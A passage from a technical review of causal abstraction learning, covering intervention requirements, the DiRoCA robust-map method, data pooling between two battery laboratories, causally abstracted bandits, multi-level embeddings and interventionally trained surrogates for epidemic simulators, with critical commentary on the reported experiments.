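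In simulations with 16 to 128 low-level variables and 3 to 8 factors, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when at least some of the mechanisms were linear. The baseline for this measure is high. In one set of tests the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, but deliberately mixing the factors at random still gave 0.58 to 0.70, so the lower scores are weak evidence that the method found the right factors. When all the mechanisms were nonlinear, the ordinary correlation fell to 0.63, as expected if the factors are only identifiable up to an arbitrary transformation. A measure that allows for nonlinear relations gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. The training data included interventions as well as observations, so these tests do not measure how well the method works on observations alone. How it behaves with the wrong number of factors is an open question.

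### Which interventions, and how many samples

Results on the number of interventions needed are more precise in causal representation learning, where the task is to recover hidden causal variables from measurements. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues for linear models with a linear measurement function. One perfect intervention per hidden variable, which cuts the variable off from its causes, is enough to identify the model and, in the worst case, necessary. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) shows that two hard interventions per variable are enough without restricting the form of the model or the measurement function.

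*Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) proves that interventions on several unknown variables at once can also identify a linear model, if they are diverse enough. If the interventions change mechanisms without cutting variables off from their causes, each variable is identifiable only up to a mixture with its ancestors.

These numbers are a guide for abstraction learning but not a bound, because the theorems rely on measurements that preserve all the information in the hidden variables, whereas τ is supposed to discard some. Learners of abstractions also often have the coarse model already, which reduces the need for interventions. In the X₁ → X₂ example, setting either variable alone is enough to rule out the swap, but setting both at once doesn't help because the swap then passes trivially.

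The choice of intervention value also affects how many samples are needed. Under do(X₁ = 2), ten samples give an average X₂ of about 1.2 with a standard error of 0.25, far from the mean of 0 that the swap would require. Under do(X₁ = 0), the two means are equal and only the variances differ, 0.64 against 1. Telling the variances apart with similar confidence takes about a hundred samples.

For the covariance method, sampling error causes errors in the estimated weights even when the solution is unique apart from signs. In the earlier example, two independent variables have variances 1 and 4, the high-level variable has variance 2.5, and both true weights are 0.71. With 100 high-level samples, the estimated high-level variance has a standard error of about 0.35. Even if the low-level variances are known exactly, an error of that size moves the second weight to 0.62 or 0.79. Reducing the standard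 error to a tenth takes 10,000 samples.

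## Maps that hold up when the noise or the models are wrong

More data reduce sampling error, but a map that fits one hospital's patients perfectly can still fail at another. The noise in an SCM includes influences such as diet and age, and its distribution varies between places and over time. Felekis and colleagues call this distribution the model's environment. Their method, DiRoCA (distributionally robust causal abstraction), looks for a map whose error stays low over a set of environments. They published it for linear models in October 2025 and extended it to nonlinear ones in January 2026.

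### A map that fits only one environment

Suppose the detailed model is

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = X₁ + U₂

where the noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The coarse model has the same equations for Y₁ and Y₂, with its own noise, and the correct map is the identity. Now consider this wrong map:

Y₁ = X₁

Y₂ = 2X₁ − X₂

Since X₂ is X₁ + U₂, the wrong map makes Y₂ equal to X₁ − U₂. U₂ is a zero-mean Gaussian, so −U₂ has the same distribution, and the wrong map has zero error without an intervention and under every do(X₁ = x).

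The environment then shifts, raising the mean of the second noise term from 0 to 1 in both models. Under do(X₁ = 2), the coarse model gives Y₂ a mean of 3 but the wrong map gives it a mean of 1, so the two distributions are a Wasserstein distance of 2 apart. The identity map still has zero error. An experiment that set X₂ would also have revealed the wrong map's error, so shifts are most dangerous when the list of interventions is short.

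Discrete models have the same weakness. *Neural Causal Abstractions* explains that if several low-level values are equally probable, one can swap the high-level values τ assigns to them without breaking consistency, even if the new map makes no causal sense. A shift that makes the probabilities unequal can reveal the mistake.

Beckers and Halpern proposed a much stricter standard, the uniform transformation. For every low-level noise distribution, there must be a high-level distribution that makes the transformation exact. But nobody can collect data from every possible environment, so Felekis and colleagues require consistency only over a limited set of relevant environments.

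### The learner and the adversary

DiRoCA assumes additive noise, so if we know the functions, we can recover the noise by subtraction, here U₂ = X₂ − X₁. If we don't, we have to estimate them first. In a linear model, the state under intervention i is a linear function of the noise, L_i U_L at the low level and H_i U_H at the high level.

Around each estimated noise distribution, the method draws a ball containing every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε (the version with squared distances). An imaginary adversary picks the worst noise in the two balls, and the learner picks the best map against it:

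min over T, max over ρ_L and ρ_H, of Σ q_i D( T L_i U_L, H_i U_H )

Here T is a matrix with a row for each high-level variable. The distributions ρ_L and ρ_H of U_L and U_H must lie within ε_L and ε_H of their estimates. The loss takes the worst case over environments and the average over interventions. The learner needs both causal graphs, ω, and samples from both models.

For Gaussian noise, the algorithm works as follows:

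1. Recover the noise at both levels and estimate its means and variances.
2. Hold the noise fixed and take five gradient steps on T that reduce the average squared Wasserstein distance.
3. Hold T fixed and take two steps on the means and variances that increase the distance.
4. If either distribution has left its ball, shrink its deviation from the estimate until it is back on the edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss barely changes.

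The version for empirical noise assumes no particular shape for the noise distribution. The adversary moves each noise sample separately, with a root-mean-square displacement of at most ε. The loss becomes the squared difference between each translated low-level sample and the high-level sample in the same row.

That loss makes sense only if each row records the same event at both levels. Suppose X and Y are standard Gaussians sampled independently, and the correct map is the identity. The identity has an average squared difference of 2, while a map that always outputs zero has one of 1. The paper's theory assumes independent noise at the two levels, so the loss fits the theory badly.

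The nonlinear extension still learns a linear T. It splits each observation into a part that the fitted functions determine and a noise residual, and the adversary moves only the residual. A shift in the noise for smoking therefore doesn't carry through to cancer, even though it would in the real system.

### Why the adversary favours small maps

The adversary shifts the two models' noise independently, although both models describe one system. In the example above, the ball around zero-mean Gaussian noise is symmetric, so for every low-level shift that increases the wrong map's loss, a mirror-image shift increases the identity's loss equally. Both maps therefore have the same worst-case loss at every radius, and DiRoCA's objective does not favor the correct one.

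Uniformity would not rule out the wrong map either, because it lets the modeller choose noise with a mean of −1 for the coarse model to make that map fit. Knowing how the coarse model's noise changed when the detailed model's noise changed would expose the mistake. Data recorded at both levels in two real environments would provide this information.

The adversary does penalise large maps. Take one variable at each level, with means m_X and m_Y and the map Y = tX. If the adversary can move the means by up to ε_L and ε_H, the largest possible gap between them is

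|t m_X − m_Y| + |t| ε_L + ε_H

The last term is the same for every map, and the middle term is a penalty on the size of t. If both means are 1, the correct map t = 1 has a worst-case gap of ε_L + ε_H and the zero map has a gap of 1 + ε_H, so the zero map has the smaller gap when ε_L exceeds 1.

Felekis and colleagues say that changing the radius moves the method between exact transformations at zero and uniform ones at infinity. The calculation contradicts the claim about infinity, because a very large radius leads to a map that discards everything. At moderate radii, the method resembles ridge regression, which also shrinks coefficients to make predictions less sensitive to noise. They also suggest that the adversary acts as an implicit regulariser. Reducing sensitivity to noise is useful, but it is a different benefit from finding a map that holds in many environments.

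### Choosing the radius

The paper proves two theorems about how large the ball must be to contain the true noise distributions. Both assume that extreme values are rare. For Gaussian noise, a sufficient radius for the two levels together is

ε = √( (log(c_L/η_L))²/N_L + (log(c_H/η_H))²/N_H )

where the N's are sample sizes, the c's are constants that depend on the environment, and each η is the accepted chance of missing the true distribution at that level. The guarantee holds with probability at least (1 − η_L)(1 − η_H).

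Without the Gaussian assumption, the radius shrinks much more slowly when there are many variables. With d > 2 variables, halving the radius takes about 2ᵈ times as many samples, which is 8 times for three variables and 64 times for six.

The theorems don't give values for the constants, so Felekis and colleagues set them by hand. They used 1 for the simple linear models and raised one constant to between 10 and 1000 for harder tasks. With the same constants and sample size, the empirical formula should give a larger radius for six variables than for three, but the paper lists 0.10 for both.

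A more basic limitation is that the theorems cover only sampling error in the training environment. Their radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but collecting more data does not shrink the difference between two hospitals, so anyone who expects a shift has to judge its likely size from other evidence.

### Tests with added noise

The main tests used two simulated linear models. The abstraction of the small model drops tar from a chain of smoking, tar and cancer, and that of the larger one reduces a six-variable version of LUCAS to three variables. Felekis and colleagues compared DiRoCA with the same learner at radius zero ("no adversary"), with a method that averages over the interventions before fitting a map, and, for empirical noise, with two variants of the regression from Abs-LiNGAM. They used five-fold cross-validation and scored each map on clean test data and on data with added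 Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation was 5 in the small model and 10 in LUCAS.

These are the errors in the Gaussian setting:

| Method | Small, clean | Small, noisy | LUCAS, clean | LUCAS, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | 2.63 | 8.43 | 5.75 | 55.11 |
| No adversary | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
| DiRoCA, radius from theory (0.11) | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| DiRoCA, radius 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |
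| DiRoCA, radius 4 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 22.99 |

With a radius of 2 or 4, DiRoCA cuts the error on noisy data by more than half. When nothing shifts, a radius of 2 raises the error by 39% on the small model and about 1% on LUCAS, and a radius of 4 raises it by 25% on LUCAS. In the empirical setting, a radius of 4 raises the error on clean data by at most about 3%, but it also lowers the error on noisy data by less, from 393 to 358 on the small model and from 1291 to 982 on LUCAS.

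The theoretical radius did worse than no adversary on the small model, with and without noise, and on both models in the empirical setting. This is strange, because a radius of 0.11 should give nearly the same map as a radius of zero. Radii of 4 and 8 gave almost identical errors. Both results suggest that where the search stops matters as much as the radius. The paper gives no rule for finding the better radii without looking at test results.

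The noise test adds noise directly to the recorded variables, even those an intervention has fixed, so it tests something narrower than a change of environment and closer to measurement error. Felekis and colleagues treat this as a proxy for shifting the noise terms, since shifts pass linearly through a linear model. But independent errors on X₁ and X₂ amount to correlated shifts in U₁ and U₂, which the method's assumptions exclude.

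They also vary the "fraction" of contaminated data, but their formula mixes each clean sample with its noisy copy instead of replacing some of the samples. This only rescales the noise, so the curves for the fraction and the noise level contain the same information.

In the small model, the natural map keeps smoking and cancer and drops tar. If that map fitted the clean data exactly, the added noise would not increase its error in the Gaussian setting, because equal noise reaches both sides of the comparison. The learner without an adversary had therefore found some other map, since its error rose from 1.25 to 6.74. DiRoCA's error rose much less, which is a good sign, but abstraction error does not measure how close either map came to the natural one.

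### Wrong functions and a wrong intervention map

To test the assumption of linearity, Felekis and colleagues trained on linear data and tested on models in which a sine or a hyperbolic tangent determined each effect. With the sine and Gaussian noise, DiRoCA had the lowest error on both models. On the small model, its error was 0.40 with the theoretical radius, against 2.96 without an adversary. On LUCAS, its error was 3.99 with radius 2, against 5.86 without an adversary. With the hyperbolic tangent, averaging first had the lowest error on LUCAS, at 3.85 against 4.08 for DiRoCA with radius 2. Several of these errors are lower than on clean linear data, perhaps because both functions keep every effect between −1 and 1.

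In another test, they reassigned some low-level interventions to the wrong high-level counterparts. On LUCAS with Gaussian noise, the errors were 5.55 for radius 2 and 5.63 without an adversary, hardly different from before. On the small model, the learner without an adversary did best, and its error fell from 1.25 to 0.71. Because the wrong counterparts lowered the error there, the test is weak evidence of tolerance to mistakes in ω.

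The corruption may have done so little on LUCAS because no sensible map could fit even the supposedly true ω well. If the appendix lists it correctly, this ω maps preventing lung cancer to an intervention on genetics. It also breaks the rule about preserving order, because it maps the intervention (smoking = 0) to (environment = 0), but (smoking = 0, lung cancer = 1) to (lung cancer = 0).

### Nonlinear models, batteries and images

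On a nonlinear version of LUCAS, which method did better depended on whether the test reused the noise samples from training. When it did, the learner without an adversary had an error of 2.42 and DiRoCA with radius 4 had an error of 13.48. With new noise, the errors were 16.39 and 8.98. Felekis and colleagues conclude that the map learned without an adversary had overfitted the noise. But that map has only 18 entries and the data have 5,000 samples per intervention, which leaves little room for overfitting. The row-by-row loss seems a likelier cause, since it favours small maps whenever the rows do not match.

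The battery data come from two real laboratories, and ω has to match machine settings that are only roughly equal, such as 110 micrometres in one and 100 in the other. On clean data, the simpler Abs-LiNGAM regression had the lowest error, 59 ± 11, compared with 73 ± 13 for DiRoCA with radius 0.5. Under heavy noise, Abs-LiNGAM's error rose to about 3,000. DiRoCA's error was 268 ± 159, which is not clearly better than the 320 ± 148 obtained without an adversary.

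DiRoCA's largest advantage was on coloured images of digits, a task adapted from *Neural Causal Abstractions*. The map turns 3,072 pixel values into a 64-number code. On clean images, the relative error was 20% with a radius of 20, 70% with the theoretical radius of about 62, and 88% without an adversary. Robustness did not reduce accuracy on clean images here, as one would expect if it works by shrinking a map with nearly 200,000 entries.

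When the test images were rotated by 90 degrees, the error was 31% for DiRoCA and about 3,600% for the non-robust map, which was learned without an adversary. Felekis and colleagues used the correct answers to adjust each method's average prediction before scoring. With that adjustment, a map that ignored the image would have an error of at most 100%, so the non-robust map is a very weak baseline. A fairer baseline would be the same learner with an ordinary penalty on the size of T, tuned as freely as the radius.

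## Using a learned map to pool data and carry over decisions

People usually learn a map to do something else, such as estimate a risk from too few patients or choose a treatment. Even an imperfect map can help. Suppose the second lab has studied only 20 smokers, half of whom would be expected to get cancer. Its estimate of that probability has a standard error of 0.11. The first lab has records of thousands of smokers, and a map translates them with a total variation error of 0.05. The translated records give an estimate that is off by at most 0.05, apart from a little sampling error, which is about as good as the second lab would get from 100 smokers of its own.

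The benefit is limited because more low-level data reduce the sampling error but not the error of the map. Once the second lab has studied 400 smokers, its own standard error is 0.025, and adding thousands of translated records could make its estimate worse.

### Two battery laboratories

Zennaro and colleagues tested data pooling on a problem from battery manufacturing. To make an electrode, a machine spreads a slurry under a bar and then dries it. The operator sets the gap under the bar, called the comma gap, which partly controls the mass of dry coating per unit of area. That mass determines how much energy the battery can store. Measurements are expensive, so public datasets are small.

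The Laboratoire de Réactivité et Chimie des Solides (LRCS) in France had published measurements for many slurries and gaps, but only 64 of them, at gaps of 75, 100 and 200 micrometres, were comparable with data from the Warwick Manufacturing Group (WMG) in Britain. WMG had recorded a coating run of about three hours, with the mass measured at 800 positions. Zennaro and colleagues averaged the 100 central positions into two measurements, which left 239 samples at six gaps from 75 to 200 micrometres. WMG had not used the gaps of 75 and 200 micrometres, so the values there are extrapolations from a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, which in effect extends a straight line.

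WMG's model is the low-level one, with arrows from the gap to two coating masses. In the LRCS model, the gap affects a single mass. Zennaro and colleagues sorted the masses into five levels, then used their joint gradient method to learn one value map for the gaps and one for the masses.

The learned gap map looks sensible because it sends 75 to 75 and 200 to 200 and keeps the other gaps in order between them. The mass map has no clear pattern, and nobody knows the true mass map. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling the gaps and the masses together could also give a very low loss.

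### What the regression errors show

To test whether the translated data were useful, Zennaro and colleagues left out one gap k at a time and predicted the coating mass there using lasso regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Felekis and colleagues later repeated the test with COTA's map. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Training data | Test data | Joint gradient method | COTA |
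|---|---|---|---|
| LRCS without k | LRCS at k | 1.86 ± 1.75 | 1.40 ± 1.39 |
| LRCS without k, all translated WMG | LRCS at k | 0.22 ± 0.26 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| LRCS and translated WMG, both without k | LRCS and translated WMG at k | 1.22 ± 0.95 | 0.80 ± 0.55 |

If the errors are in squared mass levels, as the set-up implies, adding the WMG data reduces the typical prediction error from 1.4 levels to about half a level. The large spread in the first row is unsurprising because the regression learns from only two gaps and must, for example, predict the mass at a gap of 200 from data at 75 and 100.

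Felekis and colleagues report that COTA has lower errors in all three tasks. But the first task uses no translated data, so neither map can affect the result. As expected, the variants of COTA in their appendices all have the same first-task error, 1.40 ± 1.39. The gap between the joint gradient method's 1.86 and COTA's 1.40 must therefore come from something else, perhaps the preprocessing or the regression settings. Relative to each method's own first-task error, the error in the second task is 88% lower for the joint gradient method and 86% lower for COTA, so these figures do not show that COTA's map is better.

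The third row is harder to interpret because its test set also contains translated WMG data. The fall from 1.86 to 1.22 could mean that the predictions improved or that the new test cases are easier. Each method also translates its own test cases, so 1.22 and 0.80 are errors on different data.

The main remaining evidence that pooling helps is the fall from the first row to the second, but it also has a problem. Both papers describe learning a single map from the two labs' data, and neither describes relearning it for each k. If so, the map was fitted partly to the LRCS measurements at gap k, which were supposed to be held out to test the regression.

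The problem may be severe for COTA. Because the interventions set only the gap, the method as printed picks masses more or less at random from the LRCS distribution for the matching gap, as it did with cancer in the smoking example. The "translated" WMG data would be little more than resampled LRCS data, including data from the gap that was left out.

A fairer test would relearn the map without gap k and compare the results with those from pooling the raw numbers. Zennaro and colleagues could have pooled them without a learned map because they had already converted both labs' measurements to the same units. Neither paper reports how well that works.

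It is also unclear whether a lower abstraction error leads to better predictions. Felekis and colleagues say they used the COTA map with the lowest error, but its error is lowest only by Wasserstein distance, where several maps tie at 0.006. The versions of COTA with a Hamming cost had lower Jensen-Shannon errors, but Felekis and colleagues did not report regressions that used them.

### When the best action stays best

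A map can also carry over decisions. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Regret is the reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best action. In a causal bandit, the actions are interventions on an SCM and the reward is one of its variables.

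An abstracted bandit consists of a low-level bandit, a high-level bandit and a known map between them. Value maps translate low-level actions into high-level ones. For example, if the detailed model has three doses of a drug, including zero, and the coarse model has only "treated" and "untreated", both non-zero doses map to "treated". Another value map translates the rewards.

Two errors affect the comparison. The first, e, is the usual abstraction error, here the largest Wasserstein distance between the translated rewards of an action and the rewards of its high-level counterpart. The second, s, is the reward discrepancy, the largest distance between an action's rewards before and after translation. Means cannot differ by more than the Wasserstein distance, so

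|mean reward of a − mean reward of its counterpart| ≤ e + s

One might expect an exact abstraction, with e = 0, to send the best action to the best action, but it need not. In a symmetric model, an exact map can swap the codes at both ends, which here turns the best action into the worst. Requiring the reward map to preserve order rules this out, but the sizes of the rewards can still change the ranking. Suppose the reward map sends 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 10:

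| Action | Low-level reward | Mean | High-level reward | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 1 | 1 | always 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 (60%) or 2 (40%) | 0.8 | 0 (60%) or 10 (40%) | 4 |

The abstraction is exact and preserves order, but A is best in the detailed model and B in the coarse one.

The paper proves that the best action stays best if e + s is at most half the gap between the best low-level mean and the next one. Translation can lower the best action's mean by e + s and raise the next-best action's mean by the same amount, so the guarantee requires a gap of at least 2(e + s). The example doesn't meet this condition, because the gap is 0.2 and s is about 5. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For instance, recording rewards in cents instead of dollars makes s very large without changing any ranking.

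### Three ways to transfer what a learner knows

Zennaro and colleagues compare three ways of using a solved low-level bandit to help with the high-level one. Their benchmark is UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible mean given the data so far.

The simplest method translates the best low-level action and always plays it, which requires no extra computation. But if the translated action isn't the best one, the learner never discovers this and loses the same amount in every round.

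The second method copies the low-level learner's whole sequence of actions and records the high-level rewards. If the sequence keeps trying every action, the estimated mean rewards are unbiased. But the method plays a high-level action very often if many good low-level actions map to it, which adds little regret if that action is the best high-level one and a lot otherwise. As with the first method, regret per round falls to zero in the long run only if the best low-level action maps to the best high-level action.

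The third method translates the estimated means, using a straight line fitted to the reward map, and gives each one a margin of error:

√( 2 log(2/δ) / n ) + interpolation error + e

Here n is the number of times the low-level learner tried the action, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The high-level learner discards any action whose highest plausible mean is no greater than another action's lowest plausible mean, then runs UCB on the rest, starting from the translated means. With rewards between 0 and 1, e = 0.05, a perfect interpolation, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.14. More low-level data can't reduce the margin below 0.05, so two actions whose translated means differ by less than 0.1 always need testing in the high-level bandit.

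This method seems the most useful because the learner can still correct a misleading start. In simulations, the method had lower regret than UCB when the line fitted the reward map well and higher regret when the rewards were 0.4, 0.5 and 10. It has no proven limit on regret, and computing the margin requires knowing e. The formula also assumes that the low-level learner did not choose its actions in response to earlier rewards, but UCB does choose them that way.

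The most realistic test used a model of online advertising based on data from Adobe. Zennaro and colleagues designed a coarser version that merges some campaign purposes and some products, and ignores when the advertisement goes out. Their methods had lower regret than running UCB directly on the coarse model.

### Screening actions in a cheap model

Often the detailed model is the one that matters and the coarse one is just cheaper to run. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, therefore transfer information in the opposite direction. They prove that the counterpart of the best low-level action has a mean within 2(e + s) of the best high-level mean. Their algorithm, AT-UCB, uses this as follows:

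1. Try every high-level action equally often.
2. Discard those whose estimated mean is more than a threshold below the best.
3. Run UCB on the low-level actions that map to the remaining ones.

With a threshold of 2(e + s) and enough trials in the first step, the search rarely eliminates the best action. The proven upper bound on regret is the sum of a term for the surviving actions, the regret from the high-level trials, and a small constant. It is lower than UCB's usual bound if those trials add little regret and few actions survive.

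The experiment used a simulated epidemic in ten communities of 100 people. The learner chose one community to lock down, and the reward was minus the number of infections summed over all time steps. The coarse model had four communities of 50 people and time steps four times as long. After 20 coarse trials, AT-UCB had lower regret over 100 detailed trials than plain UCB when the threshold was small. A larger threshold let more bad actions through.

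Dyer and colleagues explain that small thresholds were safe here because the best community happened to belong to the best coarse group. The theorem's threshold, 2(e + s), would probably have been useless. The detailed model counts infections among 1,000 people at 101 points in time, and the coarse one among 200 people at 26 points. If similar shares of people are infected, the detailed total is about 19 times the coarse one, so the threshold is far larger than any difference between coarse actions and nothing gets discarded. Rescaling the rewards before comparing them would help. Even then, setting the threshold requires knowing e + s, and measuring it means trying many actions in the slower, detailed model, which the method is meant to avoid.

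### Several detailed models inside one coarse model

The battery study pooled two datasets about the same process. Researchers may instead have detailed models of different, overlapping parts of a system. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro give the example of a forest. Their coarse model contains humans, predators, deer and squirrels. One detailed model covers humans, deer, squirrels and berries, and another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. Neither detailed model can be abstracted to the whole coarse model, because the first has no predators and the second has no humans.

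An embedding is an abstraction whose variable map covers only some of the high-level variables. The second model's embedding adds wolves to eagles and red deer to fallow deer, and leaves squirrels unchanged. The abstraction error is defined as before, but only over the variables the embedding covers.

Embeddings must also satisfy a condition on the graphs. For any two high-level variables that the embedding reaches, the coarse graph must have a directed path from one to the other, passing only through unreached variables, exactly when the detailed graph has such a path between their groups, passing only through dropped variables. A matching condition applies to common causes. The rest of the coarse graph is unrestricted, so it can contain extra causes and effects. If the graphs meet these conditions, the coarse model's functions can be chosen so that the embedding's interventional error is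 zero.

Even several consistent embeddings may not determine the coarse model. If one dataset covers X and Y and another covers Y and Z, neither shows how Z depends on X once Y is known. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the distributions are unique if at least one embedding constrains each causal arrow and each hidden common cause.

Their algorithm merges datasets by translating each one, stacking the results and filling in the missing values. They tested it on 2,000 samples for the first forest model and 4,000 for the second, all simulated from one larger model. For the joint distribution of deer and squirrels, the KL divergence from the truth was 0.34 with the first dataset, 0.77 with the second and 0.22 with both. The merged data came closest, as expected, but the larger dataset did much worse than the smaller one even though both describe the same animals. With that much unexplained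 variation, a single comparison is weak evidence. The maps were also exact sums chosen in advance, so the test measures the value of extra samples, not the effect of an imperfect map.

The merged data can also produce an estimate of how humans and predators are related, though no dataset recorded them together. The algorithm fills in each missing value from the two most similar records, and the datasets share only the deer and squirrel variables. It therefore treats humans and predators as unrelated among records with the same numbers of deer and squirrels. In the simulation they are unrelated overall, but both reduce the deer population, so they are generally related among records with the same number of deer. The filled-in data can therefore show an association between humans and predators that does not exist in the simulated forest, even though every map is exact.

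## Fitting a coarse surrogate to a simulator

Modellers often write detailed causal models as computer programs. Epidemiologists simulate infections person by person, and economists simulate housing markets household by household. Such programs can be too slow for testing many policies, so modellers fit a surrogate, a faster model used in place of the simulator. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes simulation as a continual trade-off between fidelity, computation and transparency. A surrogate gives up some fidelity to reduce computation and increase transparency.

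The usual method fits the surrogate to ordinary runs of the simulator, which may not determine how the system responds to a policy. Consider a standard epidemic model in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. In each time step, a share αI of the susceptible people become infected, where I is the infected share of the population. A share β of the infected people recover, and a share γ of the recovered people become susceptible again. The epidemic settles at

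I = (1 − β/α) / (1 + β/γ)

which depends only on the ratios between the three rates. With α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, 22% of people are infected, and halving all three rates leaves that figure unchanged. But if a lockdown stops new infections for five steps, the infected share falls to 7% with the original rates and to 13% with the halved ones. A surrogate fitted only to settled epidemics could have either set of rates.

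Running the simulator with lockdowns as well would settle the question. Simulators are easier to experiment on than hospitals or battery factories, because a modeller can run any intervention the program allows, as often as the computing budget permits. The modeller can also use the same random numbers with and without a lockdown.

### An epidemic simulator as a low-level model

*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) treats the simulator as the low-level SCM and the surrogate as the high-level one. In its main example, people occupy the cells of a square grid and catch a disease only from their four neighbours. A susceptible person with k infected neighbours becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, which is 0.51 when α = 0.3 and k = 2.

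The endogenous variables are the initial probability of infection, the three rates at each time step, and each person's state at each time step. The noise includes a uniform random number for each person and step, which determines whether the person changes state. A lockdown is an intervention that sets α to zero for several steps. The method needs only samples from the simulator, so users don't have to write out its SCM.

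The modeller fixes τ, which counts the susceptible, infected and recovered people at each step. Dyer and colleagues argue that policymakers usually know which totals they care about, such as the unemployment rate or the number of displaced people in each region. Training learns the other two parts together:

- The intervention map ω is a neural network that translates the simulator's three rates into rates for the surrogate. It leaves the initial infection level and the date of the lockdown unchanged.
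- The surrogate's own parameters, if it has any, determine how the rates affect the counts.

The rates need translating because the same α has different effects in the two models. On the grid an infected person can reach only four others, whereas in the standard equations everybody mixes with everybody. (As printed, τ copies the rates unchanged while ω alters them, so the two models could never agree on the rates unless ω left them alone. In practice the loss compares only the counts.)

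### The loss and its guarantee

The loss is the average abstraction error, weighted by a distribution of interventions that the modeller chooses. The discrepancy is the KL divergence of the simulator's distribution from the surrogate's, and taking it in that direction makes the problem tractable. The divergence is then the surrogate's expected negative log-probability of the simulated counts, minus a term that depends only on the simulator. Training can ignore that term, so the procedure reduces to maximum likelihood:

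1. Draw 1,000 interventions and run the simulator once under each.
2. Apply τ to each run and store the resulting counts with the intervention.
3. Adjust ω and the surrogate by gradient descent to raise the probability that the surrogate gives to the stored counts.

The surrogate must therefore have a differentiable formula for its probabilities, but the simulator needn't.

Dyer and colleagues prove that a loss of zero makes the transformation exact for almost every intervention that the distribution can produce. For imperfect surrogates with finitely many states, they bound the probability that a randomly drawn intervention has a divergence of at least ε:

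P(divergence ≥ ε) ≤ (average cross-entropy) / ε

Cross-entropy is the expected negative log-probability just mentioned. It is at least as large as the divergence, so Markov's inequality can use its average to bound the fraction of interventions whose divergence exceeds ε. But the cross-entropy also includes a contribution from the simulator's own randomness, which remains even if the surrogate is perfect. In the epidemic experiment below, the best surrogate's cross-entropy averaged about 1,990 on test runs, so the bound guarantees only that at most 10% of interventions have a divergence above about 20,000. With a divergence of even 10, one can usually tell from a single run which model produced it, so the bound is not useful here.

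### Training with and without lockdowns

The experiment compares three surrogates. The first is the standard epidemic equations, which have no parameters of their own, so only ω can be learned. The second is a recurrent neural network, which processes the rates step by step. The third is a hybrid in which a recurrent network corrects the equations' output.

Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate in two ways. "Observational" training used random rates and initial infection levels but no lockdowns. "Interventional" training added lockdowns that began between steps 5 and 10 and lasted five steps (six, according to the printed formula). Setting the rates and the initial level is already an intervention, so the comparison is between a narrower and a wider set of interventions. The table gives the median mean squared error over five repeats.

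| Surrogate | Training | Test runs including lockdowns | Test runs without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | observational | 2.24 | 0.436 |
| Equations | interventional | 0.815 | 1.84 |
| Network | observational | 4.94 | 0.295 |
| Network | interventional | 0.348 | 0.413 |
| Hybrid | observational | 1.85 | 0.252 |
| Hybrid | interventional | 0.335 | 0.359 |

Adding lockdowns to the training data cut the error on the first test by a factor of 14 for the network, 5.5 for the hybrid and 2.7 for the equations. The network probably gained most because its structure doesn't specify what a lockdown does. Without lockdowns, the rates stay constant throughout each training run, so a network that uses only the first step's rates can fit the data as well as one that responds to changes in them. In the equations, setting α to zero stops new infections whatever the training data contain.

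The wider training increases error on runs without lockdowns. Dyer and colleagues call the increase minor, which is fair for the network and the hybrid, whose errors rose by about 40%, but the error of the equations more than quadrupled. The equations have only ω to adjust, so a single translation of the rates has to suit both kinds of run.

The errors were large enough to affect decisions. In one example, the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections and then make almost no difference. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. The observational network never ranked "no lockdown" as the worst policy in five repeats, and once ranked it as the best. No interventionally trained surrogate ranked it best, though the equations failed to rank it worst in two repeats. Dyer and colleagues suggest using the ranking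 of policies as a benchmark, which makes sense because a surrogate with moderate error can still identify the best policy.

They repeated the comparison on a simulated ecosystem of grass, sheep and wolves, where the intervention introduces bears at a chosen time. Interventional training again helped every surrogate, reducing the network's squared error from 330 to 165 and the hybrid's from 223 to 179. The plain network did best, while the population equations still had an error of about 4,200 after interventional training. The paper's recommendation of hybrids therefore seems specific to the epidemic, where the equations were a good starting point.

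Both experiments drew their test interventions from the same distribution as the training ones, so they don't show how a surrogate would handle a longer lockdown, or one that only halves transmission. The surrogates also saved only a modest amount of computing time, because they ran about three times as fast as the simulators. At that speed, a user needs 1,500 surrogate runs to recover the time spent on the 1,000 simulator runs used in training, not counting the 20 minutes it takes to train each surrogate. The method would be much more worthwhile for a slower simulator.

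### Learning the causes of a chosen target

Sometimes a modeller wants to know why a simulator produces a certain result, but doesn't know which summary of its thousands of variables would explain it. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2024) presents a method for learning that summary, called targeted causal reduction. The user chooses only a target Y, such as the final speed of an object, and the method learns a high-level cause Z, its effect on Y, and the part of ω that translates interventions.

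The interventions are random shifts, each of which adds a number i to the function that sets a variable and leaves the variable's dependence on its causes intact. Hard interventions, which set variables to constants, would work badly here because fixing a late variable hides the effects of interventions on earlier ones. With shifts, the experimenter can disturb every variable in the same run and all the effects still reach the target. Shifts also have a natural physical meaning, since an external force changes an object's velocity without erasing its previous motion.

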